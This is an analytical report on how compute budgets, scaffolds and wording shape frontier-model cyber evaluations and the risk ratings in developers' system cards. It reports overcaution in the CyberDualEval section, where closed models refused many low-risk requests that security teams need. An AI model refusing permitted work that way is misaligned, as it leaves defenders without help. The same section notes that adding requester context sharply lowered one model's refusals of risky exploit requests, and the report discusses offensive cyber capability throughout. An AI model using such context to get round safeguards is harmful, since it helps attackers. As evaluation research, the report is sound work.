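AISI calls the plot of success against budget a capability curve. Its technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explains how to build one. Evaluators record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. A run that succeeded after 7 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. Averaging over all runs gives the whole curve from a single set of long runs.

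These comparisons vary the compute budget and keep the model, the tasks and the scaffold fixed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a separate study of offensive and defensive security agents, considers them the most credible kind of comparison. It also found that success on Cybench rose with budget, though by very different amounts for different models. Cutting off a long run to simulate a smaller budget has a small weakness, because a model that knew its budget was small might pace itself differently.

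The cyber data cover 71 CTF tasks and ten models from April 2025 to April 2026, with five runs per task. Five of the models also attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators told the models whether they had solved a task but gave no hints about partial progress. AISI had collected these data earlier and did not rerun the evaluations for the paper. The March post, the mid-2026 follow-up and the technical paper therefore draw on overlapping evidence and shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

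On the CTF tasks, all ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, but the paper's test for "still rising" is lenient. A curve passes if its slope over the last doubling of tokens is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points for that doubling. Each model had 355 runs, so two successes during that doubling were enough to pass. The result therefore doesn't show that a larger budget would have raised success rates much.

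On The Last Ones, the scores of three of the five models were still rising as the compute budget grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flattened at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview flattened at a high one. Two versions of Mythos Preview share that name, so even a comparison like this can mix them up. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

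The technical paper also splits progress on the CTF tasks into three parts. Between the oldest and the newest model, at average difficulty:

- *Reach*, the chance that a model could solve a task in at least two of five runs, rose by about 49 percentage points.
- *Reliability*, the share of runs that succeeded on tasks the model could solve, rose by about 22 points.
- *Efficiency* improved about fourfold, measured by the output tokens a model needed for a task it could solve.

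The efficiency gain works against the general argument about fixed budgets. If a newer model needs a quarter of the tokens an older model needs for the same task, a cap of 2.5 million tokens limits it less. The underestimate grows only because newer models can also solve harder tasks, which need more tokens.

### Time horizons at two budgets

The mid-2026 follow-up converted the curves into time horizons at an 80% success rate. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14.

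The 14-hour estimate is weakly supported because it is longer than any task in AISI's suite. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. A few weeks earlier, AISI had written that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The follow-up used a penalised fit, a statistical method that can give a finite estimate even when a model succeeds at almost everything. The sixfold increase for the single model, to 4 hours, is more reliable because it falls within the range of the tasks.

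### Why the longest tasks fail first

AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. It did this for 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relation is a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k is 1, and 1.6 times as many if k is 0.7. Under a fixed token cap, a model gets a full attempt at a ten-minute task but may run out of tokens halfway through a ten-hour one. Failures caused by the cap make the fitted time horizon too short.

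The power law also helps explain the logarithmic curve. If a suite has as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four hours, and so on, each doubling of the budget makes roughly the same number of new tasks solvable.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) provides some outside support for the exponent. It compared token use with human solving times on mathematical programming puzzles and mostly found exponents below 1, but it included only problems that a model already solved fairly reliably. In AISI's own plain-language summary, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions and a week's work billions. Those figures rise faster than AISI's formula allows. With k at most 1, a 40-hour week takes at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so it reaches a billion only if the hour already took 25 million.

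Human time is also an imperfect guide for the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. GPT-5.5's result on the sixth task is one of the clearest examples of an underestimate caused by budget alone, since AISI changed nothing else. Mythos Preview's results show that a small cap may not cause any underestimate on tasks that are easy for the model.

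Token budget is not the only limit on the time horizon. If it were, the power law would predict that 20 times as many tokens would multiply the time horizon by 20 to 72, depending on k, but the measured increases were six- and sevenfold. Models probably fail many of the longer tasks because they make mistakes they can't recover from, and because an 80% success rate requires more than a single success that used few tokens.

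### Why a correction factor goes stale

AISI's results suggest that an evaluator with a small budget could multiply the measured time horizon by six to correct for that budget, but only for a while. Among models from the past year, the fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so AISI's published doubling time depends partly on its choice of token cap.

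With a steeper trend, the gap between the two measurements widens over time. Each time the horizon at the small budget doubles, the horizon at the large budget doubles 1.6 times, and the ratio between them grows by half. After three doublings at the small budget, a correction factor of six should grow to about 21. AISI's two pairs of figures imply a smaller change, with a factor of six for the one model and seven for the frontier. Those figures are rounded estimates, and the 60% difference in slope comes from a fit to all the models of the past year, so the speed of the change is uncertain.

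Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising compute costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Larger tasks alone are enough to make a compute cap outdated, because a budget that suits models with a one-hour time horizon will be too small for models with an eight-hour one, even if neither wastes tokens.

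The evidence that newer models gain more from each extra token is less settled outside AISI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that curves shift upward over time and that the largest useful budget grows, but that the rate of gain per token "shows no consistent trend". In AISI's CTF data, the steepest curves almost always belonged to the newest models, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and slope. But AISI measures the slope from the point where a model first solves 5% of tasks to the point where its curve flattens or reaches the cap. Starting points differed much less consistently with age than final scores did, so a higher final score nearly guarantees a steeper slope, and the finding that newer models have steeper slopes is nearly the same as the finding that they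 reach higher final scores.

A correction based on a strong model can also be too large for a weak one. Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before it used up its budget, so multiplying its score would have credited it with ability it had not shown in longer runs.

### What a success costs

A low success rate can mean that a task is nearly impossible or only that solving it costs a few hundred dollars. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes distinguishing these cases by the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded.

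One of Irregular's challenges involved a misused encryption scheme. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or about $224 per success. In another, the model had to move through a network and exploit a one-day vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved.

That holds for criminals who try many targets and lose nothing when an attempt fails. Irregular accepts that it doesn't hold for an intruder targeting one well-guarded system. Its cost figures also come from test environments, and attackers may pay more against live defences or less with better tools.

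Successful runs in the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run ends when the model reaches its goal. Most of the $40.18 went to runs that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because very short runs almost never succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. They suggest measuring capability at the budget where cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending.

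That budget may be far too small to support a rule-out claim. With AISI's illustrative figures of 5% and 30%, the logarithmic formula gives the lowest cost per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. Results at that budget show how a thrifty attacker would work, but they provide little evidence of what the model can do for someone willing to spend three or four times as much per success.

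If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the failures still put a lower bound on it. After *n* independent failures, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so a success probably costs at least a third of the money spent so far. Irregular contrasts a task that a model hasn't solved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. A success on the first task probably costs more than $3,300, at least with that scaffold, and a success on the second more than 67 cents.

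### Choosing a large enough budget

AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets. Evaluators would raise the compute limit until a higher limit no longer lets the model solve harder tasks, and only from that point treat a low score as evidence of inability. This budget would differ by model and task, so evaluators would have to find it again for each release. AISI is also looking for ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but has no established method yet.

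Another way to use a large budget is to split it into many short runs, which is how Naptime got its best scores. AISI did not test this on the cyber tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks and the nearest equivalent in the paper, ten short runs beat one long run only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. The newest models gained least from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten runs than with one.

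Fixed limits are still normal, and some are tight. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for web attacks and 500 for attacks inside a network, with a two-hour limit on each task. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) limited each run to $10 and 90 minutes in its main comparison. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for cybersecurity, ran Cybench with one attempt and at most five steps. It warns that a score published without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

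Such warnings are rare. AISI's researchers checked 61 published sources, including system cards, for the benchmarks in their study and found that 42 did not state a token budget. Readers of those 42 can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the token limit.

### Where more compute adds little

The gains are much smaller in some fields. The technical paper also reports runs of six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, all with the same simple scaffold. The table shows the average gain from the usual published budget to the largest one tested.

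| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
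| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's follow-up, which starts from 1 million tokens, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. But HealthBench scores barely moved when the budget increased more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

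Hacking usually provides that feedback, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. But AISI ran the cyber tasks only with feedback, so it has not shown how much performance on them depends on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when evaluators told models whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without that feedback. On Terminal-Bench, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success.

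AISI also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. All the long runs needed compaction, and worse compaction might have caused an early plateau. Comparisons between scaffolds are also hard to interpret. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that the time limit caused most of the gap between two scaffolds on software tasks, so some published gains from better tools may come from the tools being faster under a tight limit. AISI adds that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to give precise success rates or to show where the curves flatten.

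The best evidence against worrying too much about budgets comes from AISI's own *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matched each open-weight model with the closed models that performed similarly to estimate how many months open models lag behind. Its main results used 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI repeated the test with 50 million tokens on all 96 of its tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

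A ranking can therefore hold even when the budget makes every absolute score wrong. The result also suggests that a model's ability to use extra compute depends more on its capability than on its release date. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did not pull ahead of its closed match, Claude Opus 4.6, when the budget grew, even though it came out four months later.

This check is coarse, though. AISI reports it in one footnote without scores, and it changed the task set along with the budget. Two models' scores can also move several points apart while the models remain each other's closest match. On The Last Ones, where runs could use 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also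 did no special elicitation for the open models, which it thinks may have slightly lowered their scores.

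## What system cards and papers conclude from low scores

An evaluator can report a weak test honestly by stating its settings and limiting the conclusion to them. OpenAI's 2024 system cards for GPT-4o and o1 are useful early examples because they include settings that most publishers leave out.

### OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024 and its *o1 System Card* in December. They describe much the same test. The model worked in Kali Linux, a Linux operating system that comes with security tools, where it could run commands, read the output and correct its own code. The tasks came from hacking competitions at three levels of difficulty.

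| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks in the test | 172 | more than 100 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 12 |
| Rounds of tool use per attempt | 30 | 60 |
| High-school tasks solved | 19% | 46% |
| College tasks solved | 0% | 13% |
| Professional tasks solved | 1% | 13% |
| Cyber risk rating | Low | Low |
| Warning that results are a lower bound | None in the cyber section or the section introducing the risk tests | In the section introducing the risk tests, but not in the cyber section |

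Too few attempts probably don't explain GPT-4o's zero on the college tasks. With even a 1% chance per attempt on each task, it would have solved nearly 10% of them in ten attempts at each. The set-up is more likely to have lowered the score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o stuck with failing strategies and missed key insights, which seem like limits of the model. But it also printed large files that filled its context window, which a scaffold that trims long output would prevent.

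GPT-4o solved 79 of 85 high-school tasks (93%) in Palisade's retest with Palisade's improvements, which shows how much a scaffold can matter. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 19%, because OpenAI used different tasks. In a forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wished that OpenAI had shared its tasks, or at least a sample. He thought the cyber set-up sounded good but suspected that a much more powerful scaffold was possible. He also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned fine-tuning GPT-4o for the evaluations. OpenAI did write that it had used custom training "where relevant", but it didn't say whether hacking was one of the relevant areas.

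The low cyber ratings probably did not decide either release. According to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-4o card, the rule at the time allowed the company to deploy any model rated Medium or below once its safety measures were in place. Both models were already rated Medium overall for other reasons, so a Medium cyber rating would not have changed the decision. An underestimate would have affected it only if the cyber rating was at least two levels too low.

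The rating could still affect safeguards. When OpenAI strengthened o1's protections, it focused on persuasion and on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which had risen to Medium. Cyber, which was rated Low, was not one of the areas it focused on.

### A warning that did not reach the summary

Before presenting its risk tests, OpenAI warned in the o1 card that the results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". It said more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out behaviour that its tests had missed.

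The cyber section begins on the next page with a one-sentence summary that o1 "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities to indicate medium risk". The test supports only the narrower claim that o1 did not show such an advance in OpenAI's set-up. Someone who read only the cyber section would not learn that OpenAI regarded the score as a minimum. The scores quoted there are also from the version of o1 with safety training, although OpenAI said it aimed to test the "worst known case" before such measures.

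The web version of the o1 card opens with a scorecard that reduces each risk area to a one-word rating. News outlets can easily repeat such ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, about the earlier o1-preview, reproduced a scorecard with cybersecurity at Low. Crowley's newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) reported "low risk" for everything except persuasion and attributed the tests to an external team of specialists. OpenAI had run the cyber tests itself, and its own Safety Advisory Group had recommended the ratings, so the article made an internal judgment look independent.

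The o1 card also includes a more specific caution from METR, which had tested an earlier version of o1 on general computer tasks. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than the best public model. With a slightly adapted scaffold that chose among six options at each step, it did better than that model and about as well as humans given two hours per task. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures to be probably spurious, for example because the model had misused its tools. That would leave only about 30% of them as evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

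METR concluded that its result was not a good upper bound on what o1 could do. It estimated that 70% of the failures were spurious, but that figure can't simply be applied to OpenAI's hacking tasks, which were different. OpenAI published no comparable estimate for those tasks, so the number of spurious failures on them is unknown.

The American and British government institutes also tested o1 before release, but OpenAI did not include their findings in the card. NIST reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking tasks, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. In OpenAI's own test, o1 did no better than its predecessor.

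### Testing a version with a known weakness

o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the college tasks and 13% of the professional ones. Its predecessor, o1-preview, solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

According to the web version of the o1 card, OpenAI ran the risk evaluations on a near-final version of the model. Further training before the December release improved how well the model followed formats and instructions, and therefore reduced a weakness that OpenAI had blamed for a low score. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same and the changes were incremental. The cyber section contains no score for the released version.

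The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised this in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and who said the tests used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon described the evaluations as "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what they can do.

That purpose makes the choice of version harder to defend. Certifying a model as safe requires an upper bound on its hacking ability, and testing a version with a known weakness can only lower the score. In advertising, the same choice would merely undersell the model. The effect on o1's rating may still have been small. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low, so it would presumably have rated o1 the same even if the released version had matched o1-preview's 25% on college tasks.

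### From "Low" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI has changed how it words its cyber conclusions several times. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 "doesn't improve upon existing tools" for reconnaissance, exploitation and moving through networks. This claim about marginal risk was based on expert judgment alone. OpenAI's 2024 system cards gave scores and a rating.

In 2025 OpenAI adopted a second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. The new version dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. OpenAI's first system card under this version reported that the models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area.

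OpenAI stopped reporting high-school CTF results in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) because the tasks had become too easy to be informative. A year earlier, GPT-4o had scored 19% on them.

The framework attaches a required response to each level, and OpenAI prints a short form of it in its system cards.

| Level | Cyber ability | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before deployment |
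| Critical | The model finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. | A halt to further development until safeguards of a Critical standard exist |

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached that level but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

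OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level. OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it rated the model Critical, a decision it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

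OpenAI's 2024 system cards gave a model a low rating unless the tests showed that it had reached a higher level, so a weak test made a lower rating more likely. A precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof, so the developer assigns the higher level unless the tests rule it out. Weak tests rule out very little, so under this rule they should lead to higher ratings.

The improvement depends on the developer admitting that a test was weak, which in Kaur's terms means honestly estimating q₁, the chance that a capable model would have passed. A developer who overestimates q₁ will still rule out a level that the model has reached, even if the developer fully follows a precautionary policy.

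Precautionary ratings are also poorer measures of capability. OpenAI moved from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, but that interval doesn't show how fast the models improved, because part of it may reflect a lower standard of evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating isn't directly comparable with o3's failure to reach High, because the first was based on suspected capability and the second on test results.

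A Critical rating also makes the release decision depend on safeguards. Once OpenAI stopped claiming that Astra lacked the dangerous ability, it had to justify release by arguing that the safeguards were good enough, which a test of ability alone can't show.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind put it

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes formal levels for cyber ability, called critical capability levels. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system cards that its Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber. Anthropic still released Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, and the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons. But without a defined level, outsiders have no fixed standard for checking such a decision, or a decision to release the next model generally.

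Anthropic's recent research is fairly open about test settings. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how models did on ExploitBench when asked to exploit 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model had 300 turns and three trials. In a second variant, also with three trials, the scaffold prompted a model to continue if it stopped too early, which corrects one common cause of underelicitation.

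Across both variants, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, the ability to run any program it chose inside V8, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with this scaffold. One other model on the leaderboard achieved it on two flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold. Cheng and colleagues report this exception immediately after the claim it qualifies.

Scoring rules can also lower a result. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, models had two hours to exploit each of 898 patched flaws, and the main score counted only attacks through the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times under that rule and 36 times when any route counted, while Mythos Preview succeeded 157 and 226 times. The stricter rule therefore cut Opus 4.6's result by 58% and Mythos Preview's by 31%. Excluding other routes makes sense for researchers measuring a particular skill, but an intruder can use any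 flaw that works.

The post's conclusion leaves out most of these settings. It describes February's strongest models as only barely able to develop exploits, even in simulations with most defences switched off. Opus 4.6's 15 successes fit that description, but they came from two-hour attempts, so they don't establish the limit of what the model could do.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind evaluation paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 tasks: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The tasks were existing private ones from an outside company, which reduces the chance that the model had seen the answers.

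Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that frontier AI mainly adds speed and scale. This fits poorly with their argument in the same paper that the main danger of AI in hacking is a drastic drop in the time and skill needed for steps that used to require rare expertise. They propose measuring how much time and skill a model saves at each step, which a count of solved tasks can't do. A model that does 90% of the work on a hard task and then fails scores zero, but it might save a skilled attacker days.

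### Academic papers and old models

Outside cybersecurity, too, papers commonly draw general claims about AI from one model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first published in May and revised in September, audited how often this happens. From 112,303 records that matched language-model keywords between January 2022 and April 2026, it identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

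The study measured how far each model was from the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

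The size of the gap depends a lot on test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Estimated dates that are too late would inflate the gap, because newer models would have come out between the actual test and the estimated date. The papers with stated dates may also come from more careful teams that chose better models. Either way, the typical paper lagged behind, but by how much is uncertain.

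The findings on wording and disclosure bear more directly on low scores:

- About 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).
- The odds of such a general claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.
- Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether that feature was on.

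Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small handicaps can combine. If nine settings, such as tools, reasoning and prompts, each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, 39% is left. At 95% each, 63% is left. This assumes that the settings act independently, which they accept is a simplification. For example, extra compute can partly replace a better scaffold.

The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, and they caution that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They used a language model to read the papers and checked its readings against those of other models on a sample of 150, because they lacked the resources for a human panel to read the whole collection. They also tested whether the pattern differed between favourable and unfavourable findings and found no support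 for a difference, so the audit gives no reason to think that only sceptical papers have this problem.

Cybersecurity was not one of the five fields, but the same habits appear there, in both directions. Rodriguez and colleagues generalised from a model in Google's smaller, faster line, and the title of Fang and colleagues' paper credited "LLM Agents" with what only GPT-4 had done. In cybersecurity, a general claim that AI can't hack may also reassure people who decide how fast to patch their systems.

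### Are ability tests enough to decide a release?

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) criticize what developers test rather than how well they elicit a model's abilities. In *CyberDualEval*, they call existing evaluations "critically insufficient to ensure safe model releases". They argue that ability tests ignore whether a model would help an attacker, while refusal tests mostly use openly malicious requests. Many real requests are ambiguous, since a defender and an attacker may both want a program that demonstrates a flaw.

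Saebo and colleagues' benchmark has 430 vulnerable programs. For each one, they separately ask a model to explain the flaw, write a demonstration that triggers it, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into a weapon. The researchers treated all explanations, and demonstrations rated 1 or 2, as safe and everything else as risky, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

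To check that the ratings were meaningful, they also gave two open-weight models a demonstration and asked for an exploit. With the most dangerous type of demonstration, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. The experts gave identical ratings in only about half of their pairwise comparisons, but in 82% they agreed on whether the demonstration was safe or risky.

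Saebo and colleagues tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the team could check.

Astra came closest to a policy of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else, which gives a rough picture of its public safeguards after the Critical rating. Those safeguards blocked every demonstration and exploit request in the test, including 157 demonstrations that the experts considered low-risk. This caution makes repairs harder for security teams who need such demonstrations.

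The benchmark could also mislead a careless reader about what the models can do. Its threat score is the share of risky requests that a model completes, with refusals counted as failures. Five closed models scored zero because they refused, and nearly all the closed models' refusals came from the provider's filters or from switching the request to another model. A zero is evidence that the filters worked on these prompts, but not that the underlying model couldn't write the exploit.

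The result has limits even as evidence about filters. When the team added ordinary context about who was asking, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8% on a subset of 50 tasks. The refusal rates of three other models hardly changed.

CyberDualEval is a weak test of ability by the standards of the previous two sections. It used one completion per request and each provider's default reasoning level, though its budget of 5 million tokens is larger than many evaluations use. Different models also ran in different scaffolds. Its scores for the open-weight models are therefore lower bounds on their ability too.

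Saebo and colleagues want models to have to pass tests like theirs before public release. For a hosted model, such tests would measure the safeguards on which the release depends, which a CTF score doesn't do. But a developer would still need a well-elicited ability test to know how much damage the model could do if those safeguards failed.

### The developers' case

Developers have several reasonable answers to the charge that they test too weakly. The first is that good elicitation takes effort. Long runs cost little money, but developers also need skilled people to adapt the scaffold to the model, read transcripts to find spurious failures and sometimes train a special version. OpenAI says it tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting for its 2024 tests where they were relevant, and had to repeat the work as models changed. Roon said OpenAI didn't retest the final o1 because progress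 had become so rapid that the company had to write more cards.

No developer can anticipate every scaffold. Naptime came two months after Meta's test, and companies now release new agent software all the time. If a developer had to wait until nobody could improve on its test result, it would never release anything. OpenAI's answer in the o1 card was to release the model in stages and learn from monitoring how people used it. That plan is sensible for a hosted model but much less useful for one with open weights.

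When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability, according to Cheng and colleagues. Developers may also worry about overestimating a model's hacking ability, because that can lead to filters that block defenders.

These arguments are a better excuse for imperfect scores than for imperfect wording. METR had less access than OpenAI to information about how o1 was trained to use tools, yet it found large gains from modest changes to the scaffold and said plainly that its result was not an upper bound. The developer is usually best placed to make those changes, and it always knows its own settings.

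Publishing the test settings takes almost no effort. OpenAI's 2024 system cards gave the number of attempts and tool rounds, which is more than many publications report, but their cyber sections did not state a token budget or how often a single attempt succeeded. Without the single-attempt success rate, a reader can't distinguish a model that reliably solves 13% of professional tasks from one that solves them only occasionally. OpenAI could also have included its own warning in the cyber summary by adding one sentence, stating that o1 fell short of Medium within 12 attempts of 60 rounds each and that the tested version followed instructions less well than the version being released.

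## Zero-days and live intrusions by models already rated

System cards report tests that an evaluator designed, while field reports describe what happened when someone used a model on real software or a real network. Field reports have an advantage over benchmarks because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw exists. To overturn an earlier claim, a field report must meet the same conditions as a retest.

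### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Google's early results made its models look poor at finding vulnerabilities. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Gemini 1.0 models with a command line solved entry-level CTF tasks but not longer ones, and that their accuracy on two code-reading tasks was "notably low". The next generation was not clearly better. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on several vulnerability-detection tests as between 51% and 67%. Guessing scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of safe and vulnerable samples.

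In October 2024, Big Sleep, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, one of the most widely used database engines. Project Zero and Google DeepMind had built Big Sleep as the successor to Naptime. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

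The researchers gave the agent a good deal of help. They chose SQLite, partly because a team in a US government competition had recently found a lesser bug there. They collected recent changes to its code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the code and its description and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. They thought this suited current models better than an open-ended search because the agent could start from a definite theory. They also gave the agent a debugger and a version of SQLite with internal checks switched on, so the error caused an immediate crash.

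The agent found the flaw indirectly. It started with a vague idea about a different part of the code, fixed a test that would not run, and crashed the program through a bug only loosely related to the original change. It explained the flaw well only after the crash. Project Zero noted that human researchers often work this way too.

Afterwards the team tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, the standard automated method of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the team acknowledged that its fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw because of how its developers had configured it. Project Zero thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

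Big Sleep's find weakened the view that Gemini 1.5 Pro was bad at spotting flaws. It did not contradict any claim by Google, which had published low scores but had not said that the model could not find a real vulnerability. Google's detection tests measured how well the model judged code, whereas Big Sleep could run the program and see whether it crashed. Project Zero does not say how many code changes or runs it tried, so the success rate is unknown.

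In July 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had identified another SQLite flaw before attackers could exploit it (The Hacker News, *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, 2025). Google had released stronger models by then, so this find is weak evidence of what Gemini 1.5 Pro could do.

### o3 and the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, said the company's evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

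The same month, OpenAI rated o3 below High in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*. With 12 attempts per task, o3 solved 89% of high-school CTF tasks, 68% of college tasks and 59% of professional ones. Four months earlier, o1 had solved 13% of the professional tasks. OpenAI judged o3's 59% too low for a High rating but did not state what share would have been enough.

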